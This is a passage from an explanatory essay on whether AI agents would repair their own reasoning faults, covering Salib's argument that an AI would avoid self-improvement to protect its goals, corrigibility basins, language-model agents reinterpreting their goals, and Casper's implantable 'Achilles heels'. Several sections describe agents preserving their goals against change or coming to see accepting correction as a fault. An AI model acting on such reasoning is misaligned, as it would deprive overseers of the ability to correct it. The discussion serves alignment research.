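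The comparison describes a possibility and does not show which limits are of this kind. Krueger admits that rationality does not lie on a single scale, although he thinks the difficulty of proving a successor trustworthy may make the comparison closer than it looks. He also thinks that evolution-like selection and random changes could push AI systems past limits they would not cross by choice. Many repairs, such as learning to carry digits, involve no such limit because they do not require a new form of rationality.

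### Goal-directed agents and route planners

In the discussion under the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that convergent rationality applies to advanced agents, but only to the extent that they pursue goals. Engineers can also build systems that do not pursue goals, and he gave Google Maps as an example. A route planner of this kind searches possible routes and displays the best one it finds. It does not search possible changes to itself, or compare futures in which it gives better and worse directions. If its map includes a bridge that closed last year, its users lose time, but the mistake does not frustrate any goal of the planner.

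Another commenter in the same discussion, Steve, described the opposite case, in which an agent's goal concerns the future state of the world. Such an agent should become better at pursuing its goal over time, including by finding and erasing irrational behaviour that its designers hard-coded. Unlike the route planner, an agent whose goal was to get parcels to their destinations would have a reason to correct the map.

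Krueger called Shah's position reasonable but said nobody knows whether it is true. He thought it possible to build an agent that pursues goals very competently while the hypotheses it can consider remain restricted. They therefore disagree about agents in the middle, which have goals but cannot represent some of their own limits. Shah's distinction is convincing for agents at either extreme. But anyone who wants AI systems to stay as they are can take little lasting comfort from it, because people have strong reasons to build agents that pursue goals. Krueger considered this a larger source of risk than convergent rationality.

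### An improved successor as a threat

The law professor Peter Salib (2023) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that even a capable agent with goals would usually decline to improve itself. He posted the paper online that May, and Lawfare published it in May 2024. Salib credits an unpublished paper by Joshua Gans, in circulation by 2017, with the first formal treatment of the question, but thinks it relied on assumptions that were too strong.

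People who fear advanced AI reason that a more capable system may have goals that conflict with theirs, that it will seek power and resources whatever its goals are, and that the alignment problem, making its goals match theirs, is hard. Salib observes that an AI about to create a better AI faces the same problem. When he writes of an AI "fearing" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it were afraid.

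Suppose AI1 makes paperclips and wants to build a more capable AI2. AI1 could copy its objective function, the formula that scored its performance in training, into AI2. But if the formula counts only the paperclips a system makes itself, AI2 will compete with AI1 for steel and probably win.

AI1 might try to avoid this by having both systems share a single score. Salib argues that this would still fail, because AI1's actual goal may differ from what the score measures. Training rewarded AI1 for making paperclips, but AI1 always made them by bending metal, so it may have come to value the bending. AI2 might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The shared score would then rise while AI1 got less of what it wants.

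Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it happens in practice. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys and use them to open chests, but was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

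AI1 could not copy its love of bending into AI2 either, because its billions of parameters encode that goal in a form AI1 cannot yet read. Changing itself through further training would carry the same danger as building a separate system. Some readers asked why the AI could not make small changes and restore a backup if its goals shifted. Salib replied in the forum that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals, so it would not want to restore the backup.

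Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor with itself. Salib considers all six possible orders. He thinks recognising the danger will most likely come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the most advanced AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that developed in this order would stop improving itself at roughly human level until it had solved alignment. An AI that solved alignment before it could improve AI would start improving itself as soon as it could.

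Salib's argument assumes that a rational agent has reason to protect its present goals. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could reason faultlessly and still create a successor with different goals. Gallow's results favour Salib on this point, because preserving its desires is one of the few things that Gallow's randomly motivated agent tends to choose.

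### Small repairs and large upgrades

Salib's argument is mainly about large upgrades. He calls self-improvement that only makes an AI's hardware faster "relatively limited and low-risk", though he adds that a great increase in speed might still change the AI's goals. In his forum replies, he accepted that some other improvements also carry less risk but thought they would increase an AI's abilities less. That limitation hardly matters for self-repair, because a repair can be useful without transforming the AI. The delivery planner can replace its addition routine, run the old and new versions on a thousand past orders, and confirm that only the sums have changed.

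The method of repair matters more than its size. If the fault lies in a trained network and the agent can remove it only by retraining, even a small correction may alter the agent's goal. Suppose repairing fault A would gain an agent 895,000 units, net of the search. Its remaining decisions would otherwise earn it 1,000,000,000 units, all of which it would lose if its goal changed. The repair is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a change is below about 1 in 1,100. An upgrade that doubled the agent's earnings would be worthwhile even if that chance were almost 1 in 2.

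Salib's argument can be especially strong for a small repair, because a small benefit justifies only a tiny risk. This does not mean that agents will prefer upgrades to repairs, since the upgrade would probably also be riskier. The argument applies when the agent cannot change the faulty part without disturbing its goals, but it gives the agent little reason to avoid the repair if the agent can edit that part separately and test the result.

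### Conditions for the incentive

An agent has an incentive to repair a fault only if four conditions hold. The first is that it has a goal about the future, because a repair uses resources now and brings benefits later. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day makes about 42 in an hour. If its goal covers only the next hour, a search that removes fault A nine times in ten is worth at most about 37 units to it, even if the agent runs for years.

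The system also needs a model of itself that represents its reasoning as something that could work differently. Without one, it can't recognise the benefit or the danger of a repair. A route planner, for example, models the roads but not its own reasoning. Salib likewise holds that an agent needs a self-model to deliberately improve itself, and he excludes from his argument tools that people use to improve AI but that lack even a basic model of their own goals.

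The agent must also have the means to change itself, such as permission to edit its code or the ability to build a successor. An agent without such means could still have a reason to acquire them, or to work around the fault by checking its sums with a calculator, but it cannot yet repair the fault.

Finally, the agent must judge that the benefits of the repair outweigh its drawbacks. The drawbacks include the computing time, whatever the agent could have done instead, any loss of other agents' trust, and any risk to the agent's goals. These conditions apply to each fault separately. For example, an agent might be able to replace its addition routine in a second but have to retrain its whole network to remove a false belief. It may then have an incentive to repair its arithmetic but not the belief.

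## The view that agents repair only what they count as faults

To repair a fault, an agent must judge that something is wrong and that a proposed change would be better. It can make that judgment only with the beliefs, preferences and rules it already has. A capable agent might therefore correct many of its mistakes but indefinitely keep those it does not count as mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this view in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They compare two AIs. One keeps making overconfident, wrong predictions about biology experiments, so it has a reason to correct whatever produces the errors. The other wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall and has no fault by its own standards. When it examines its goal, it finds that having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, which it wants.

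The same reasoning applies to an agent that could switch to a goal that is easier to achieve. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* raises the possibility that highly intelligent systems will do this. The baker would refuse to change its goal to making cheesecakes three centimetres tall, even though it would then succeed every time, because it would judge the change by the number of 300-metre cheesecakes that result.

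Some repairs could remove a trait that people value. Yudkowsky and Soares describe curiosity as a rough substitute for calculating the value of information, which is how much an agent expects learning something to improve its choice. Suppose an agent can buy from a known supplier worth 10 units to it, or from a new one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. Without more information, it should stay with the known supplier. If it investigates first, it will get 16 half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 13, so the information is worth 3 units. A very curious agent might spend 5 units to find out. An agent that can calculate the information's value might delete its curiosity and rely on the calculation instead. If curiosity was only a means for this agent, the deletion is a successful repair, though people who value curiosity for its own sake would see it as a loss.

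Yudkowsky and Soares think people treat their own origins in much the same way. Natural selection shaped human desires by how well they spread genes, but few people who reflect on their lives decide to spend them donating sperm or eggs. They judge by what they care about now, and they would rather love a few children.

An agent may also conclude, by its present standards, that it should replace them. *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes believing in a way of reasoning from endorsing it on reflection, and quotes Yudkowsky's joke that the rules require consequentialism, good people are deontologists, and virtue ethics is what works. A consequentialist judges everything by its results, including moral theories, so if the joke were true, a consequentialist would have to recommend virtue ethics. The view that agents repair only what they count as faults therefore allows large changes to an agent's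 standards, and implies only that the agent uses its old standards to choose the new ones.

### Faults that growing knowledge does not correct

Yudkowsky, in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), tried to separate the faults a self-improving AI would remove from those it would keep. He expected that as an AI got better at understanding the world, it would overcome trouble with general relativity, an inability to beat people at poker, or a tendency to crash when it sees a picture of a dolphin, even if nobody worked on these problems specifically. The dolphin example assumes that the AI learns of the crash or replaces the faulty component for some other reason.

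Agents preserve some other properties. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that taking it would lead to deaths, which he does not want. A murderer would refuse the opposite pill. Yudkowsky calls such a property a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, meaning that agents can have different versions of it and an agent with any one version will, other things being equal, choose to keep that version. Goals are the standard example. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of decision theories and prior probabilities, and gives this as one reason MIRI studied decision theory rather than computer vision.

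If he is right, some faults in how an agent makes choices or forms beliefs are as durable as its goals. The best-developed example concerns causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.

### A causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor examined the agent earlier and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box.

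A causal decision theorist reasons that its choice cannot affect what is already in the box. If *q* is the probability that the box is full, the two options are worth

both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000
one box: *q* × $1,000,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so the agent takes both. If the predictor is always right, the agent gets $1,000, while agents that take one box get $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take one box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000.

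Suppose that at 7 a.m. the agent can write a successor, which will play two games that afternoon. In one game, the predictor will examine the successor at noon. In the other, the predictor examined the original agent at 6 a.m., used what it learned to predict the successor's choice, and has already prepared the box. The original agent assumes that the noon prediction will be correct and compares three designs for the successor by their causal effects.

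| Successor's rule | Value of the game with the noon prediction | Value of the game with the 6 a.m. prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | $1,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |
| Take one box only if the predictor's information comes from after 7 a.m. | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The choice of design at 7 a.m. affects what the predictor finds at noon, so choosing a successor that takes one box in the noon game causes the million to be there. The choice can't affect what the predictor found at 6 a.m., so in that game *q* is the same for every design, and a successor that takes both boxes gets an extra $1,000. The third design is therefore best by the agent's own rule.

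*Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes this successor. The successor treats the moment when the original agent wrote its code as having a "magical significance", and acts as though it controls only things that correlate with its choices and that its creation could have influenced. Any agents it creates will use the same dividing line. However many successors follow, none moves the line back to 6 a.m., much as counting up from zero never reaches ω in Krueger's comparison.

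If the early predictor was also correct, it foresaw that the successor would take both boxes and left the opaque box empty. The successor then wins $1,001,000 from the two games. The original agent would have won $2,000, and an agent always disposed to take one box would have won $2,000,000, so the repair removes half of the shortfall.

More information would not help with the other half. The agent may know that the predictor is accurate and that agents who take one box become rich, and it can calculate every figure above. But it attributes the lost million to a prediction it could not affect, so it sees nothing in its own reasoning to correct. An agent that followed the rival updateless decision theory would choose as if it controlled everything logically correlated with its choice, including the prediction at 6 a.m., and would take one box in both games. This rule and the one the causal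 decision theorist's successor follows both appear to be reflectively stable, so agents that start from different theories can end up with different rules.

The remaining weakness could also matter in bargaining. Suppose one agent proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. An opponent that studied the causal decision theorist before 7 a.m. might commit to rejecting any offer below $9.99. The causal decision theorist would then offer $9.99 and keep one cent. It could build a successor that never offers more than $5, but it expects the opponent to reject $5 from the successor too, leaving the successor with nothing. It therefore builds a successor that also offers $9.99.

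This exploitation works only if the opponent can recognise the successor's origins, which the successor might be able to hide. A very powerful agent might also prevent such opponents from appearing. These are good reasons to doubt that the weakness would be disastrous in practice, but neither would lead the agent to regard it as a fault.

### Is taking both boxes a fault?

The commenter dxu listed both causal decision theory and the certainty that 51 is prime among the ways of reasoning that an agent would choose to drop. Defenders of the theory can accept that the agent would change itself and still deny that it had a fault.

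In their view, the predictor rewards irrationality. A person who takes both boxes almost always chooses between nothing and $1,000, and sensibly takes the $1,000. A person who takes one box almost always chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and takes the smaller amount. The second person ends up richer because they had better options, even though they made the worse choice. Writing a successor that takes one box is then like accepting payment to become irrational. If an eccentric billionaire offered an agent a million dollars to become certain that 51 is prime, the agent might do well to accept, even though the belief would still be false.

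Defining a reasoning fault as a defect that makes an agent less successful at its own goal does not settle whether taking both boxes is a fault, because the two sides disagree about what counts as success. Taking both is faultless if success means doing as well as possible with the boxes as they are, but a costly mistake if it means having the disposition that leaves agents richest in such situations. Causal decision theory favours the first meaning, so a designer who thinks the theory is wrong cannot expect an agent that follows it to discover this merely by becoming more capable.

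### A prior that recommends itself

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. A Bayesian agent wants its copies to have the same prior, or that prior updated on evidence, so it deliberately passes the prior on. In contrast, dxu's agent saw no need to build in its belief that 51 is prime.

Suppose a stranger asks an agent for 5 units and promises 10²⁰ units in return. If the agent's prior and everything it knows about such strangers leave a one in 10¹⁵ chance that the promise is genuine, paying has an expected return of 100,000 units, so the agent pays. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky points out that learning more about other things might not rid an agent of this weakness, though it would correct a mistaken belief about gravity.

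A more extreme prior treats past success as evidence of future failure. Consider an urn of red and white balls from which someone has drawn *R* red balls and *W* white ones. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the probability that the next ball will be red as

(*R* + 1) / (*R* + *W* + 2).

An agent with the opposite expectations would use

(*W* + 1) / (*R* + *W* + 2).

After 98 red balls and no white ones, Laplace's rule gives a 99% probability of red and the opposite rule gives 1%. The opposite rule is still consistent, because it gives exactly the right probabilities for an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, if someone returns each drawn ball and adds one of the other colour. In most of the world, though, it performs terribly.

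An agent that notices this may still keep the rule if it uses the rule itself to decide whether to keep it. The rule has failed 98 times out of 98, so the agent calculates a 99% chance that it will succeed next time. Laplace's rule would have succeeded all 98 times, so the agent gives it a 1% chance. The agent concludes that replacing its own rule would be a disastrous mistake, and each further failure makes it more confident of this.

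Nobody is likely to build such an agent. A mind that applied the rule to everything could hardly learn to walk across a room, and both natural selection and ordinary training would eliminate it early. The agent would also have reason to keep the rule only while the rule was failing, since a long run of successes would lead the agent to abandon it. The example still shows that an agent can examine its entire record and draw the wrong lesson from it. Priors like the one behind Pascal's mugging are a more realistic concern, because an agent can do well with such a prior for years before anyone exploits it.

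### Starting from methods of philosophy

People change their minds about Newcomb's problem by considering arguments, comparing cases and looking for principles that seem less arbitrary, not by calculating the causal effects of changing their minds. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has suggested that an AI able to do philosophy this way could correct faults that a causal decision theorist would preserve.

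Dai puts the suggestion in terms of basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which a process leads to the same end. He guesses that correct metaphilosophy, the right methods for doing philosophy, has a larger basin than correct decision theory. An agent with somewhat poor methods might use them to find better ones, while an agent with a somewhat wrong decision theory might settle on another wrong one. His evidence is that humans clearly do not start with a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one, but may well have methods of argument that would.

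Dai also doubts that researchers could solve decision theory and then give an AI the answer. Nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and a proposed definition might itself be flawed. Researchers could not be sure they had found every flaw, however long they searched. He therefore wants an AI to be able to find and fix such flaws after it is built.

Good philosophy is hard to recognise. Factoring a large number may take enormous computation, but anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. People who don't know how to solve a philosophical problem usually don't know what computation would solve it either, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Dai himself considers it a serious risk that an AI would do philosophy badly and reach a subtly mistaken decision theory.

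There may be no objective check for some concepts. An agent can compare its weather forecast with the next day's weather, but it can't test in the same way how much weight to give a tiny chance of a vast loss, or what makes a belief rational when the evidence doesn't settle the question. If it defends its principles by saying that they have worked, it needs a standard for what counts as working, and that standard comes from the same principles. Two agents could therefore agree about every observation and still each regard the other's principles as confused.

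Early choices about such concepts may also be hard to reverse. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever the wisest version of itself would have wanted at the start, and defines "wisest" using its current method for setting priors. It might later conclude that rational belief doesn't involve priors, but the commitment would still bind it to the old method. An AI that left the meaning of "wisest" open could avoid this, but it would need a way to tell improvement from mere change.

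Dai's suggestion is attractive because it describes a kind of self-repair that can improve the standards themselves. So far it rests mainly on an impression of how human philosophy works, and nobody knows whether human philosophy converges on the right answers.

### Agents that want their approximations improved

Dai's post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* responds to a hopeful argument that the AI researcher Paul Christiano made in 2017. Christiano considered an agent with an imperfect version of its overseer's preferences. If that version is the agent's own final goal, the agent will normally build successors that share it, and the distortion will persist. But Christiano preferred a corrigible agent, meaning one that helps its overseer correct it. Such an agent wants its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences. Even if it knows them only roughly, it knows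 that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

For example, an overseer might want parcels delivered before noon without waking the neighbours. An agent whose final goal is early delivery finds nothing to repair if it learns that the neighbours have complained. Another agent wants to do whatever the overseer prefers and believes that this means delivering early. It learns from the same complaints that its belief was wrong, so it corrects it.

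Under Christiano's proposal, some mistakes about what people want thus become false beliefs, which an agent has an ordinary instrumental reason to correct. Designers would only have to get close enough for this process to begin. Christiano compares successive AI systems to people walking along the floor of a ravine, where the slopes guide them back, rather than along a balance beam, where any false step means a fall. He thinks the most important preferences are easy to predict. For example, an AI needs no detailed knowledge of people to work out that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to turn off. He concedes that the picture is a simplification and that some small changes to an agent could still take it out of the ravine.

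Dai objects in the post that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted. People can give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, prefer advisers who confirm what they already believe, or misjudge new situations, such as receiving messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them. A corrigible AI would learn these preferences too. For a good result, the human and AI together would have to correct the human's mistakes, which requires a broad basin around human values as well as around corrigibility. If such a basin exists, it would also make other approaches safer, including having an AI learn human values directly.

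A commenter replied that the basin might be broad for a system that is careful in the right way. Such a system would look for mistakes in its reasoning using its current best idea of what a mistake is. If it started close enough to good principles, it could remove errors faster than it introduced them. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough, and gave a generous estimate of three people working full-time on the relevant questions in connection with AI risk.

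The corrigibility basin argument also faces an engineering objection. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can fix the leaks and poor handling that show up there, but the ship must later survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Fixing every fault found on the lake will not prepare the ship for that storm unless the builders also understand how the ocean differs.

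For an AI, the equivalent of the storm might come after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about why it does what it does. Christiano's agent would report any problem it noticed. But its wish to satisfy its developers might last only until it had thought about that wish for long enough. Before then it would have no such problem to report, and it would have to guess about its future self much as its developers do. According to the essay, better tools for inspecting AI systems would improve the odds somewhat, but the benefit would probably run out once developers had fixed the visible problems.

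An agent may come to see its willingness to accept correction as a fault. MIRI's original idea of corrigibility was an AI that understands it may be flawed and therefore defers to its designers. An agent that comes to trust its own reasoning completely will see deference as an unnecessary restriction, since it expects to do better without it. To prevent this, the designers would need the agent to stay permanently unsure about some of its reasoning while becoming confident about much else. The essay considers this possible in principle but very hard to build into a realistic system. Christiano's version of corrigibility avoids part of the difficulty, because an agent that wants what its overseer wants has no separate goal that deference could obstruct. It still depends on the agent continuing to want this after reflection.

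### Language-model agents that reason about their goals

A 2025 argument applies this concern to agents built on language models. It starts with an agent that is helpful, honest and harmless at release and can work on long tasks and remember some of its conclusions. To do such tasks well, the agent has to ask what each step is for. If a user wants a report and the agent is collecting sales figures, it should check whether the report needs them. The same habit could lead it to ask why it is following the user's request at all.

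An agent's developers may have intended its final goal to be following instructions, but training does not give the agent a record of its final goal to look up. The agent has to infer what it wants from its own tendencies, and several goals might fit them. It could conclude that it wants to follow instructions, to help people in some broader sense, or to pursue something nobody intended. If it remembers that conclusion, it will base later decisions on it.

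This process can change an agent's behaviour without changing its final goal. If an agent wrongly believed that it wanted above all to follow instructions, correcting that belief would be a successful repair by its own standards, even if its developers had been relying on the mistake. Some people have hoped to make an AI falsely believe that it wants a good future, so that it will rebuild itself to want one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this idea fairly foolish, because an AI capable of such a difficult reconstruction would probably notice the deception.

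One objection is that reasoning about a goal does not give an agent the power to abandon it. People who question why they get thirsty still get thirsty. Developers train language models heavily to follow instructions, so that tendency may be more like thirst than like an opinion. The reply is that hunger strikers stay hungry but refuse food because they have adopted an explicit goal that overrides their hunger. The analogy is suggestive, but a language model may not adopt explicit goals the way a person does.

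Training could make an agent either less or more likely to change its goals. An agent that abandons its task halfway through will fail, so training on long tasks discourages it from changing goals. But this pressure weakens once the agent rarely changes goals during training, and may be too weak to keep its goals stable in an unfamiliar situation later. Long tasks also reward an agent for reconsidering its subgoals and for working out what a user meant. Developers would have to encourage this reasoning while discouraging very similar reasoning about the agent's highest-level goals.

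Reflection might also make goals more stable. An agent with several goals will eventually notice that they compete for its time, and that a less important goal could displace a more important one. It then has a reason to decide on its priorities and protect them from later changes. If it does this while it still interprets its goals as its developers intended, it could keep those goals as it becomes more capable. But it also has a reason to check that it has identified its priorities correctly before protecting them, and checking could lead it to a different interpretation.

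## The view that faults on unconsidered inputs survive

An agent can also keep a fault that it would remove if it knew about it. A causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem knows what it has lost and still sees no mistake in its reasoning. By contrast, an agent with fault B, which loses 1,000,000 units on one input in a million, would agree that B is a fault. But if the agent's model of what could happen doesn't include that input, nothing prompts the agent to look for the fault. On this view, the fault can last as long as the agent does, however well the agent performs at everything else.

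### Casper's Achilles Heel hypothesis

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) applies this idea to AI systems at or above human level. It defines an Achilles heel as a weakness, judged by the system's own objectives, that leads to predictably poor decisions in certain situations but rarely or never in those the system ordinarily encounters.

Such a weakness must meet four conditions. Designers or a training process must be able to introduce it (implantability), and it must reliably persist over time (stability). It must cause failures in niche situations (impairment) with little or no loss of performance in typical ones (subtlety). Fault B meets the impairment and subtlety conditions by construction, and the dispute is over whether it is stable.

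Casper's hypothesis is that highly effective goal-directed agents, even superintelligent ones, can have and keep Achilles heels. He says it would be false if people could rarely or never build systems at or above the human level with these obvious failures. Refuting it would therefore take a general result about how such systems can be built, whereas a few lasting examples would support it. Because the hypothesis concerns what is possible, it gives no estimate of how common these weaknesses would be.

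One of his examples is a game that a causal decision theorist keeps losing. An agent may choose box A or box B. A reliable predictor has already examined the agent's code, put a debt of $1 in the box it expects the agent to choose, and put $3 in the other. Let *r* be the probability, by the agent's lights, that the predictor expected A. The boxes are then worth

box A: *r* × (−$1) + (1 − *r*) × $3 = $3 − $4*r*
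box B: *r* × $3 + (1 − *r*) × (−$1) = $4*r* − $1.

The two values always add up to $2, so the better box is worth at least $1 whatever *r* is. The agent plays and loses $1. It can lose 1,000 rounds in a row and still calculate that the next round is worth at least $1, because it treats the contents of the boxes as fixed and independent of its choice.

The agent's choice here is harder to defend than taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where one can say that the predictor rewards irrational people. This agent could have kept its money by walking away. If it had to decide whether to join the game before choosing a box, it might decline, because it could foresee that its later choice would lose. The trap therefore works best when the agent joins and chooses a box in a single act.

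In the other example, researchers tell Sleeping Beauty on Sunday that they will toss a fair coin while she sleeps. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. "Halfers" say 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3 because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

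Suppose Beauty is a halfer who follows causal decision theory. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average, so she accepts. Each time she wakes, he offers another bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. She values it at half of $11 minus half of $9, or $1, and accepts again.

| | Sunday's bet | Bets on waking | Total |
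|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$13 | +$11 | −$2 |
| Tails | +$16 | −$9 − $9 | −$2 |

She loses $2 however the coin lands. Causal decision theory contributes to the loss because she counts only the bet in front of her and ignores that, after tails, she will accept the same bet on both days. A thirder would value the waking bet at about −$2.33 and refuse it. Few people will face this bookmaker, but an operator can start a program twice and wipe its memory in between.

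Casper describes ways each weakness could arise. An agent that learns by comparing its winnings with what another choice would have won tends towards causal decision theory. An agent trained on Sleeping Beauty puzzles may become a halfer if it is rewarded for being right once per experiment rather than once per awakening. Both agents could perform normally almost everywhere else.

The examples are less convincing as evidence that the weaknesses are stable, as Casper concedes. He writes that an agent can recognise the mistakes of any decision theory that is at all useful by using the theory to decide whether to keep it. A system may also build its successors without the training procedure that implanted a weakness. Most of the weaknesses in his survey are therefore not stable by default in a system that creates other agents. A system might also fix some of them after reading about them, possibly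 in his paper.

This concession applies only to agents that can anticipate the problem. A causal decision theorist has a reason to build a successor that avoids the box game if it has thought of that game, or at least of predictors who read code. If it has thought of neither, it compares possible successors by how they would perform in the situations it does represent, where the weakness does no harm. A fault can therefore persist because the agent hasn't considered the situations in which it matters, even when the agent's own principles would condemn the fault.

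### An estimate with an entry missing

An agent decides whether to repair a fault by using its own estimate of *p* × *L*, the chance that the fault shows on a decision times the loss when it does. To form this estimate, it can go through the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ in its model and calculate

P(*x*₁)*L*(*x*₁) + P(*x*₂)*L*(*x*₂) + … + P(*x*ₙ)*L*(*x*ₙ).

The probabilities in this sum already add up to 1. An input that the agent has never considered has no term in the sum, so the fault's effect on that input adds nothing to the total.

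Over a million decisions, a search that uses 5,000 units and removes fault B nine times in ten is actually worth a net 895,000 units. But the agent estimates the loss from B at zero, so it values the search at −5,000 units and does not carry it out. Rechecking the calculation would give the same answer, because the arithmetic is correct.

The estimate also stays the same if the fault gets worse. If B lost a billion units instead of a million, the estimate would still leave out that loss. The agent therefore has no incentive to repair a fault on an unconsidered input, however much damage the fault does. For a fault like A, which loses 1 unit on every decision, the incentive to repair grows with the damage.

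Greater capability helps only if it adds inputs to the agent's model. It probably would, since a better reasoner thinks of more possibilities. This is the main reason to doubt that the same fault could survive every increase in ability. But an agent could also use extra computing power to evaluate the inputs already in its model more precisely, without adding the missing ones. Omohundro's "all possible vulnerabilities" can include only those the agent can represent, as dxu's agent could represent the hash string written in its utility function.

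How long a fault of this kind survives depends on how often its trigger occurs. At 1,000 decisions a day, fault B will probably show within a few years. If the agent survives the loss and traces it to the right input, it has now considered that input. At the same rate, a trigger that occurs once in a trillion decisions has about a 1 in 270,000 chance of appearing in ten years. If a fault destroys the agent the first time it shows, the agent cannot repair it afterward.

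An agent may also have good economic reasons to leave a rare fault alone. Suppose it knows that it loses 1,000 units on one input in a million. Over a million decisions it expects to lose 1,000 units, so it would be foolish to spend 5,000 on a search. Its choice would change with the figures. If it had ten million decisions to make, the expected loss would be 10,000 units and the search would be worthwhile. It would also search over a million decisions if doing so took only 500 units.

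An agent that has not considered the trigger for fault B responds to none of them and would not give up even 1 unit for the search. One way to tell the two agents apart is to inform each of its fault. The economising agent learns nothing and continues as before, while the agent with fault B starts searching because it had been making a mistake by its own standards.

### Models in which nobody is unaware

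Economists call the failure to consider a possibility unawareness, and they have studied it partly to understand contracts. A man might hire a builder without knowing that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants it, and without knowing that he doesn't know. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) showed that the usual models of knowledge cannot describe this kind of ignorance.

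Those models start from a state space Ω, a list of all the complete ways the world might be. An event *E* is a set of states, such as all those in which the driveway is illegal. *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows that *E* has occurred, and *U*(*E*) is the set in which the agent is unaware of *E*. The symbol ¬ picks out all the states not in a set. Dekel and colleagues impose three conditions on unawareness:

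- An agent that is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that it does not know *E*.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event *E*, so *K*(*U*(*E*)) is empty.
- An agent that is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E*.

Most models add an assumption called necessitation, under which the agent always knows that some state in Ω is the true one. From these premises the result follows in one line:

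*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅.

Suppose the man is unaware of *E*. By the third condition, he is unaware of being unaware. The first condition then implies that he does not know that he does not know he is unaware. But by the second condition, "he does not know he is unaware" is true in every state, so not knowing it means not knowing Ω, which necessitation rules out. So there is no state in which he is unaware of *E*, and the same holds for every other event.

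If the model gives up necessitation but still assumes that an agent who knows one thing also knows whatever it implies, then an agent who is unaware of anything knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues found a small model that avoids both assumptions, but the agent in it fails to recognise trivial truths about matters it is aware of. When they required it to recognise those truths, the impossibility returned.

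Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of each state in these models as both the modeller's and the agent's description of how the world might be. An unaware agent needs its own, less complete descriptions, in which a statement about the driveway rule is neither true nor false. Dekel and colleagues show by example that their result does not apply to a model with such extra states, though they do not claim that the model is a useful theory of choice.

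Others think the result proves less than economists believe. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that an unaware agent's knowledge violates necessitation anyway, so one cannot use necessitation to refute the standard model. It also proposes a revised version of the model that allows for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and defends the standard model for two of them. The dispute is about which mathematics can describe an unaware agent. Whichever side is right, an agent that leaves an input out of its model has no term for that input in its estimate of loss.

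The result limits what we can conclude from formal arguments that agents will repair themselves. Some models, like that of Tětek and colleagues, cannot represent inputs the agent has not considered. A proof in such a model that agents remove faults that hinder their goals is no evidence about whether they would remove fault B when its trigger is one of those inputs.

Unawareness in this sense means failing to foresee a possibility, and it can be easy to end. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have realized that she did not know. Similarly, a designer can add an obsolete order format to an agent's model by asking how the agent handles it, but only if the designer has thought of that format.

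Agents can also be unaware of steps in reasoning. *Unawareness of Theorems* studies agents that are otherwise rational but make mistakes, including numerical ones, because they are unaware of a theorem. For example, an agent might guess that 51 is prime because it has never thought of the rule that a number is divisible by three if its digits add up to a multiple of three. Such an agent may still reason perfectly well from everything it has considered.

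### Beliefs after a discovery

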